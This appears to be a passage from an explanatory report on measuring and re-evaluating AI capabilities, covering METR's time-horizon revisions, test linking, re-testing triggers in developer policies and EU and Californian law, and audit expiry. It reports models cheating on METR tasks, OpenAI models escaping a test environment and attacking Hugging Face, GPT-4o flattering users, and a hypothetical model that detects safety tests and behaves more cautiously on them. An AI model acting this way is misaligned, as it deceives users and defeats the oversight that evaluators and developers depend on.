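With a curve this shallow, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a lot. If the success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes rises from 50% to 55% and the curve keeps its steepness, the horizon grows by 41%, to almost 6 hours 50 minutes. Repairing or replacing a few tasks can easily shift a success rate by 5 points. One of the measure's main developers complained in a January note (METR, 2026) that many people overstate the precision of the estimates.

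### New tasks, new software and a corrected formula

That same month, METR (2026) replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with version 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time of 53 others. Most of the faulty tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

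| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR also ran Opus 4.5 on the original tasks with the new software and got 270 minutes. The rise from 289 to 320 minutes therefore combines a 19-minute fall when the software changed with a 50-minute rise when the tasks changed, and either could be partly noise. The software change affected models differently. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse on the original tasks in Inspect, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes.

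*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) offers a possible explanation for GPT-4's large drop. It refits METR's data with a model that estimates how hard each task is for AI systems separately from how long it takes people. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30, so GPT-4's estimated time horizon can fall a lot even if it does only slightly worse on the new tasks. For the same reason, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

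The revision also changed the apparent speed of progress. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for individual horizons. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. Individual horizons changed much more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis allowed for people's failed attempts. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks,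 which would distort the trend as well.

In March 2026 the horizons changed again, although the tasks and the models' answers were the same. METR (2026) had found a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty on large values of *β* that made every curve too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The 320-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 predates this correction, so the corrected value could be as low as 256 minutes. This kind of revision is the easiest to handle because anyone with the saved results can recalculate all the old values.

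Grading rules had a far larger effect on METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR flags suspicious runs using keyword searches and language models, and several people then review them. Reviewers can become stricter over time, so an evaluator comparing Sol with an older model should apply the same rule to both models' transcripts.

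### Ceilings

Two of the three estimates for Sol are also above 16 hours, where METR calls the suite's results unreliable. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, none over 30 hours, and METR had human completion times for only five of them. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends largely on the curve's assumed shape.

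METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. When METR replaced the model's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes and refitted the curve, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. If the suite had included enough 20- and 40-hour tasks, the results on those tasks would have determined the curve at long task lengths, and the easy tasks would have affected the horizon less.

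A suite can also have too few tasks in the middle. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had just 14 tasks. The tasks added in version 1.1 helped make estimates more precise. The upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite to 2.3 times on version 1.1.

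By February 2026 METR (2026) considered even version 1.1 nearly saturated. In November it published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Such tasks can measure more capable models, but they also test judgement, which the earlier suite mostly left out, and they rely on people's opinions instead of an automatic check. A lower score on the new suite than on the old one would therefore not show that a model had got worse at software engineering.

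### Old and new systems on old and new tasks

The most direct way to compare results after a test has changed is to run the old system on the new test. If the evaluator has also run the new system on the old test, they have four results, as METR does for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because time horizons grow by multiplication, it makes more sense to compare them as ratios than as differences.

| Comparison | Ratio | What it measures |
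|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to GPT-5, both on the original suite (289/138) | 2.1 | The difference between the models on the old tasks |
| Opus 4.5 to GPT-5, both on version 1.1 (320/214) | 1.5 | The difference between the models on the new tasks |
| GPT-5 on version 1.1 to GPT-5 on the original suite (214/138) | 1.6 | The effect of the new test on GPT-5 |
| Opus 4.5 on version 1.1 to Opus 4.5 on the original suite (320/289) | 1.1 | The effect of the new test on Opus 4.5 |
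| Opus 4.5 on version 1.1 to GPT-5 on the original suite (320/138) | 2.3 | Both effects mixed together |

Someone who noted GPT-5's result in 2025 and looked up Opus 4.5's after the revision would have made the comparison in the last row, which overstates the gain on either suite.

The evaluator also can't derive a general conversion factor from one model. Opus 4.5's horizon rose 11% when the test changed. Applying that factor to GPT-5 predicts a horizon of 153 minutes on version 1.1, but METR measured 214. The change had an even larger effect on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. Opus 4.5's horizon is 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the original suite and 89 times as long on version 1.1. Some of these discrepancies are noise, and METR's intervals are wide. But those intervals account for a new draw of tasks, so they overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models that attempted the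 same tasks.

Rerunning an old system requires that it still be available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the original suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR used the old estimates for those three in both of its long-run trends. Both trends give a doubling time of 196 days, but their earliest points are identical, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

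A rerun can also be uninformative. If the new tasks are so hard that the January system fails all of them, the company cannot tell how close the system came to solving them. The new testing software may also not suit the old system, as happened with GPT-4o and o3 in Inspect. Running the July system on the old tasks avoids both problems, but that system may solve nearly all of the tasks, or the tasks may have been in its training data.

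### Anchor tasks

When the old system is gone, the company can still compare results on anchor tasks, which test designers deliberately keep in both versions of the test. METR's revision of its suite kept 155 of the original 170 tasks and left 102 of those unchanged. If two systems attempt 102 tasks once each and get different results on a fifth of them, their scores must differ by more than about 9 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Anchors therefore need repeated runs, and there should be a good number of them at every level of difficulty. If the anchors are all easy coding tasks, systems will soon solve nearly all of them, and the company cannot use them to check for changes in other skills.

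The best anchor tasks are old, but the longer a task has been in use, the more likely it is to have leaked into training data. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so it can check for this by leaving out the public ones. Removing the 34 public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a group of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

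This probably isn't a leak, although it looks like one. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these ones. The tasks ask for a program to be made as fast or as accurate as possible, and Opus 4.6 does well on other tasks of that type. METR suspects that a few tasks have a large influence on the result. A gap between scores on public and private tasks is therefore a reason to investigate further, and an evaluator needs private tasks to detect it.

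### Linking tests with a statistical model

If two tests share no tasks, or too few, systems that have taken both can connect them. The usual tool comes from item-response theory, which school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each system a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that the score *s* follows

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

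or, written the other way round,

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

Suppose a company's January system scored 50% on an old test and is no longer available. Its July system has taken only a new test, on which it scored 73%. A third system scored 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and that the old test has a difficulty of 0.

1. The January system's 50% gives it a capability of ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.
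2. The third system's 73% on the old test gives it a capability of about 1.
3. Its 27% on the new test is about −1 on the same scale, so the new test has a difficulty of 1 − (−1) = 2.
4. The July system's 73% on the new test puts it 1 above that difficulty, at 3.

The formula then fills in the missing scores:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| January system | 50% | 12% (calculated) |
| Third system | 73% | 27% |
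| July system | 95% (calculated) | 73% |

The raw scores, 50% and 73%, suggest a gain of 23 points. If the same test had been used both times, the gain would have been 45 points on the old test or 61 on the new one. The gain is smaller on the old test because the July system scores close to that test's maximum. On the capability scale, the gain is 3 whichever test is used.

The result depends on the assumed slopes. If the new test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 1.5 and the July system's capability would be 2, a third lower than the first estimate. The company cannot estimate the slope from one linking system, so it needs at least two with clearly different capabilities. It also has to assume that a single number describes each system's capability. If the third system is unusually bad at the skills the new test emphasises, the company will overestimate both the test's difficulty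 and the July system's capability.

Leaked anchors distort the estimates in a similar way, and the error carries over to later systems. Suppose the January system solves 50% of the anchor tasks, and the July system would solve 60% but scores 80% because some of the answers were in its training data. Its estimated capability is then 1.39 when it should be 0.41. The July system also attempts some new tasks that have not leaked, and solves half of them. The difficulty of these tasks is therefore also estimated at 1.39, which implies that the January system would solve only 20% of them, when it would actually solve 40%. Any later system tested only on the new tasks will get a capability estimate that is 0.98 too high, even if it was never trained on the anchors. Evaluators can look for anchors that have become easier much faster than comparable tasks and remove them, but this fails if most of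 the anchors leaked together.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks, linking them through the many models that have taken several of them. Nguyen and Fithian contrast it with METR's time horizon, which measures capability in human working time. This makes the time horizon easy to interpret but limits it to tasks that people can be timed on. Epoch's index can combine very different benchmarks, but its scale is harder to interpret. Old values on the index can also change, because new results change the estimated difficulties. For example, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one, so a company that uses the index should take both values it compares from the same edition.

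METR used a version of the index in November 2026, when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio would be the same if the index started from a different zero or used larger points. But it is accurate only if a point represents as much progress near the top of the scale as further down, and only the assumed curve guarantees that. If the points that Anthropic's models gained after October 2025 each represented 20% less progress than the earlier ones, the true ratio would be about 1.5.

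## When an earlier evaluation stops being valid

An earlier score may no longer describe the system that people use, even when an evaluator can put it on the same scale as a newer one. Suppose a developer tests a model without web access in January, publishes a safety report and adds web access in March. Someone then has to decide whether the January report still counts. Developers and regulators usually settle this beforehand by choosing a trigger, an event that obliges the developer to test again. It can be a date, a certain amount of extra training, a specified change to the system, a measured change in its outputs, or an incident. Every trigger misses some changes because it relies on an assumption about how systems change.

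### Elapsed time and training compute

Anthropic has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- Automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the "effective compute".
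- Six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

Effective compute expresses better performance as the amount of training compute that would have produced it. If a new model uses 3 times the compute of the last one assessed and its training methods are twice as efficient, its effective compute is about 6 times as large, so the company has to run the full assessment. Small increases add up because each new model is compared with the last one assessed. If two successive models each triple effective compute, the second has 9 times as much as the last model assessed and triggers the assessment.

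The compute condition can miss a change that involves no training. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so this measure would not have captured a better scaffold added later, such as the one that nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. The six-month condition covered such gains, but Anthropic counted them in calendar time because "we do not yet have a metric" for their effect.

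Elapsed time is a good proxy for capability change only if improvements arrive at a steady pace. If a company tests its agent every six months, starting on 1 January, and adds a powerful new tool on 10 January, the next test comes 172 days after the change. A temporary fault, such as the 15-day bug in Claude Code in spring 2026, can also start and end between two tests.

Testing more often can lower the quality of each test. The first version of the policy set a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) reports finishing one round three days late and then extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. A rushed test can therefore produce a recent baseline that understates the model's capabilities.

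Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains neither of the old conditions. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report "every 3-6 months" on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report describes the models as of a date at most 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

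The new wording has no number, so Anthropic can consider tools and scaffolds as well as training, but outsiders cannot check whether a release should have triggered an analysis. The comparison with all earlier models can also miss improvements in weaker models. For example, a developer's best model might score 60% on a biology test and have strict safeguards, while a cheaper model with lighter safeguards rises from 30% to 55% after an update. Because the cheaper model is still less capable, the developer could wait until the next regular report to publish a new analysis of its risks.

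### Specified changes and incidents

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies mainly on a list of events to determine when to run capability tests. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release, and agents that substantially extend what its systems can do. It also retests an existing model after a significant change in how it is deployed, if the change makes the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The framework's examples are allowing customers to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding significant features.

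This reflects how systems change better than a compute threshold does, because a new feature counts even if the weights are the same. The last item on the list, which covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", is harder to apply. OpenAI can only discover an unexpected increase by measuring it, so it has to run some test before it can tell whether the item applies. Small gains can also add up unnoticed unless OpenAI compares each update with the last fully tested version.

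The list also does not cover changes outside biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. For example, it leaves out the change in April 2025, when an update caused GPT-4o to flatter a great many users.

An evaluation can stop being valid even if the system has not changed. OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and commits to reassessing its tests as elicitation techniques improve. New evidence can also change a conclusion. OpenAI first announced that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the higher of its framework's two levels. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it concluded that the model did meet that level, and attributed the change to further evidence and additional evaluations.

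Incidents can overturn the assumptions behind a safety report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The following month, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was revising its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes made since the incident. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

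An incident is strong evidence that an earlier judgement was wrong, but it arrives late. Suppose a system becomes able to break into a common type of server in March, a criminal uses it for that in May, and the victim notices in September. The earlier evaluation has been out of date for six months before anyone has a reason to repeat it. An incident also does not show whether the ability was new, since earlier testers may have failed to draw it out.

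### European and Californian rules

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines several triggers for reassessing a model. Providers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their grounds for accepting its risks have been "materially undermined". Further training, new tools, more computation during use, a serious incident, or evidence that the original tests were invalid could all do this. For their most capable models, signatories must also provide an update at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed. Between updates, they run lighter evaluations at points they define themselves. The Code therefore covers most of the ways a system can change, but the provider decides which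 changes are material.

The European Commission also uses a compute threshold, but to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10²³ operations, about 33 times less than the threshold. Davidson and colleagues found that improvements using this little compute often raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, typically takes little compute too. A company below the threshold has fewer legal duties, but the original evaluation may no longer describe its version.

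The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

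This trigger depends on someone noticing the change. Suppose a firm sells a recruitment tool built on a hosted language model. The model's vendor adjusts a safety filter, and the tool begins to reject more applicants with gaps in their CVs. The firm has changed nothing and has no reason to repeat its assessment, even if the change affects applicants enough to count as a substantial modification.

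California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law lets developers decide what counts as substantial, but those with annual revenue above $500 million must explain their criteria in their published frameworks. A developer could choose a criterion based only on changes to the weights and would then not have to report a new scaffold that makes the same model much better at finding security flaws.

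In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so any gap in the company's own triggers may also affect how it meets its legal duties.

### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, because repeating a full assessment after every change would be impractical. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if it was "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appears in the technical documentation.

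The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea furthest, for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA's guidance for devices with AI asks for three parts:

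| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it intends to make, and how they will affect the device's performance |
| Modification protocol | Which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests a new version must pass, and how it will deliver the update and inform users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and how the protocol limits the risks |

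An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and when the image is good enough. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the FDA singled out Caption Guidance partly because its manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan.

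In a hypothetical plan for such a device, the manufacturer intends to retrain the software on images from new types of ultrasound probe. It commits to testing each new version by having nurses scan 200 patients and having cardiologists judge the images without knowing which version the nurses used. The new version must produce usable images for at least 90% of patients and do no more than 2 percentage points worse than the authorised version in any age group. If it fails, the old version stays in use. Software that diagnosed a heart defect from the images would have a different purpose, so the manufacturer would need a new authorisation.

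The plan sets the tasks, the grader, the acceptable loss and the baseline before anyone sees a result. The manufacturer compares every version with the authorised version, not just the previous one, so small losses cannot add up unnoticed.

The method transfers poorly to general-purpose systems because it depends on a narrow intended use. A cardiologist can judge whether an ultrasound image is usable, but no comparable test covers everything people do with a chatbot. The developer also cannot describe the effects of a change in advance. Training a model to repair software may make it better at attacking software, and a developer who expected only the first effect would not have written an acceptance test for the second. Finally, a device maker normally decides when its own software changes, but a company that builds on a hosted model does not decide when that model changes.

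The approach is more promising for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model. An insurer that uses a model only to sort complaints into 12 categories can specify in advance how accurate any replacement must be. It would still have to prevent the vendor from replacing the model before the new one has been tested.

### The expiry of an audit

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examines what happens to an audit when the vendor controls the model. New York City, for example, requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited for bias, and the result serves as evidence for up to a year. Facchini defines an audit's temporal validity as the period during which its result accurately describes what the audited model name returns. Facchini's experiment measured a propensity rather than a capability, but capability tests of hosted models depend on the vendor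 in the same way.

Facchini's audit asked language models to decide whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same within each comparison, while the founder's name and university varied. Each run tested 216 combinations 25 times each, or 5,400 requests. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

Of the four models in the first audit, only one was still available in the same way a year later:

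| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available under the same dated name |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn on 14 May 2026 from the service used for the audit |

In all 16 runs on the original pitch, founders from elite universities received more money. With GPT-4.1, this premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size after a year. The successors of the other models also favoured these founders, but by different amounts. Facchini concludes that the bias persists across the whole class of models, but that evidence of its size applies only to the model tested and goes out of date.

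A vendor can invalidate an audit in two ways. In version drift, the vendor keeps the same model behind the name but changes its infrastructure, filters or default settings. In product drift, the vendor replaces or removes the model. For instance, from 8 October 2026, less than four weeks after the September audit, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google documented this switch, but vendors' promised notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the vendor had not given the notice it promised.

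The evidence for product drift is strong, since the models are no longer available. The evidence for version drift is weaker because it comes from only one model. The 2025 and 2026 prompts were identical byte for byte, so a change of wording cannot explain the difference. But Facchini did not record which model answered in 2025, and describes version drift as an interpretation, not an established cause. The theory also took its present form only after the first two rounds of data. In three of the four pairs of old and new models, the two models were tested a year apart, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of time.

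Whether a smaller premium invalidates an audit also depends on what the audit was used for. Suppose a fund allows an average gap of up to €50,000 between the two groups of founders, and the gap has shrunk by a fifth since the audit. If the audit found €60,000, the gap is now €48,000 and the verdict changes from fail to pass. If the audit found €100,000, the gap is now €80,000 and the verdict is still fail, although the number is out of date.

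Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models, recording the exact model version with every response, and repeating an audit when the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule. A class audit suits a bias that all models share, but it provides little information about a capability that only one model has or about the size of an effect. Auditors can repeat an audit after each change only if vendors announce the changes, so Facchini wants this to be mandatory.

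### Drift limits and validity periods

Models that learn during use may have no distinct new version to announce. In January 2026, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed several responses. A regulator could set drift bounds, which are limits on how far a deployed model may move from its tested state before the developer must retest it. Developers could keep update logs of what the model has learned, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed. They could also separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Evaluators could state how long they expect a result to remain valid, and certification could become continuous.

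Barez does not give a formula for the validity period, but a simple one shows what an evaluator would need. Let *s* be the measured score on a dangerous task, *u* its margin of error, *L* the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and *r* the fastest plausible increase per month. The result remains valid for

*V* = (*L* − *s* − *u*) / *r*

months. If the score is 40% with a margin of 3 points, the limit is 50% and the score can rise by at most 1 point a month, the result is good for seven months. The weak point is *r*. Past changes may suggest a steady rate, but a new tool that adds 12 points takes the system over the limit on its first day.

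Drift bounds pose a similar difficulty because researchers have not agreed on how to measure drift. A measure based on wording raises false alarms over changes that do not affect ability, and one based on average scores can miss a dangerous gain. Suppose a developer tests its model on 1,000 tasks and sets the limit at a change of 2 percentage points in the average score. If the model used to fail all five tasks about dangerous viruses and now solves them, the average rises by only half a point. The developer could set a separate limit for each field, but only for fields it has thought of.

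Continuous testing can also make an evaluation less valid. Barez warns that a model which learns from its interactions will learn from evaluations too, and may become better at passing them without becoming safer. In one of his hypothetical cases, a coding assistant learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and answers them more cautiously than ordinary requests. Testing an isolated copy avoids this only if the questions stay out of later training data.

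Monitoring takes considerable computing power even without full evaluations. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which a large developer can absorb more easily than a small one. Barez acknowledges that none of his proposals is fully developed, and that the theory needed to define safe limits for a changing system is not yet mature.

A developer can compensate for some of these weaknesses by combining triggers, since their blind spots differ:

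| Trigger | Presumed baseline | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The system on the last test date, assumed to change gradually | A sudden change soon after the test, or a fault that comes and goes between tests |
| Added training compute | The last model assessed, defined by its weights | New tools, scaffolds and memory, and cheap fine-tuning |
| Specified system change | The last documented set-up | Changes that nobody announces, or that look minor one at a time |
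| Measured drift | A stored set of outputs or scores | A gain in a field the measure leaves out or averages away |
| Incident | The safety case that people relied on before the incident | Abilities that nobody has used yet, and harm that nobody has noticed |
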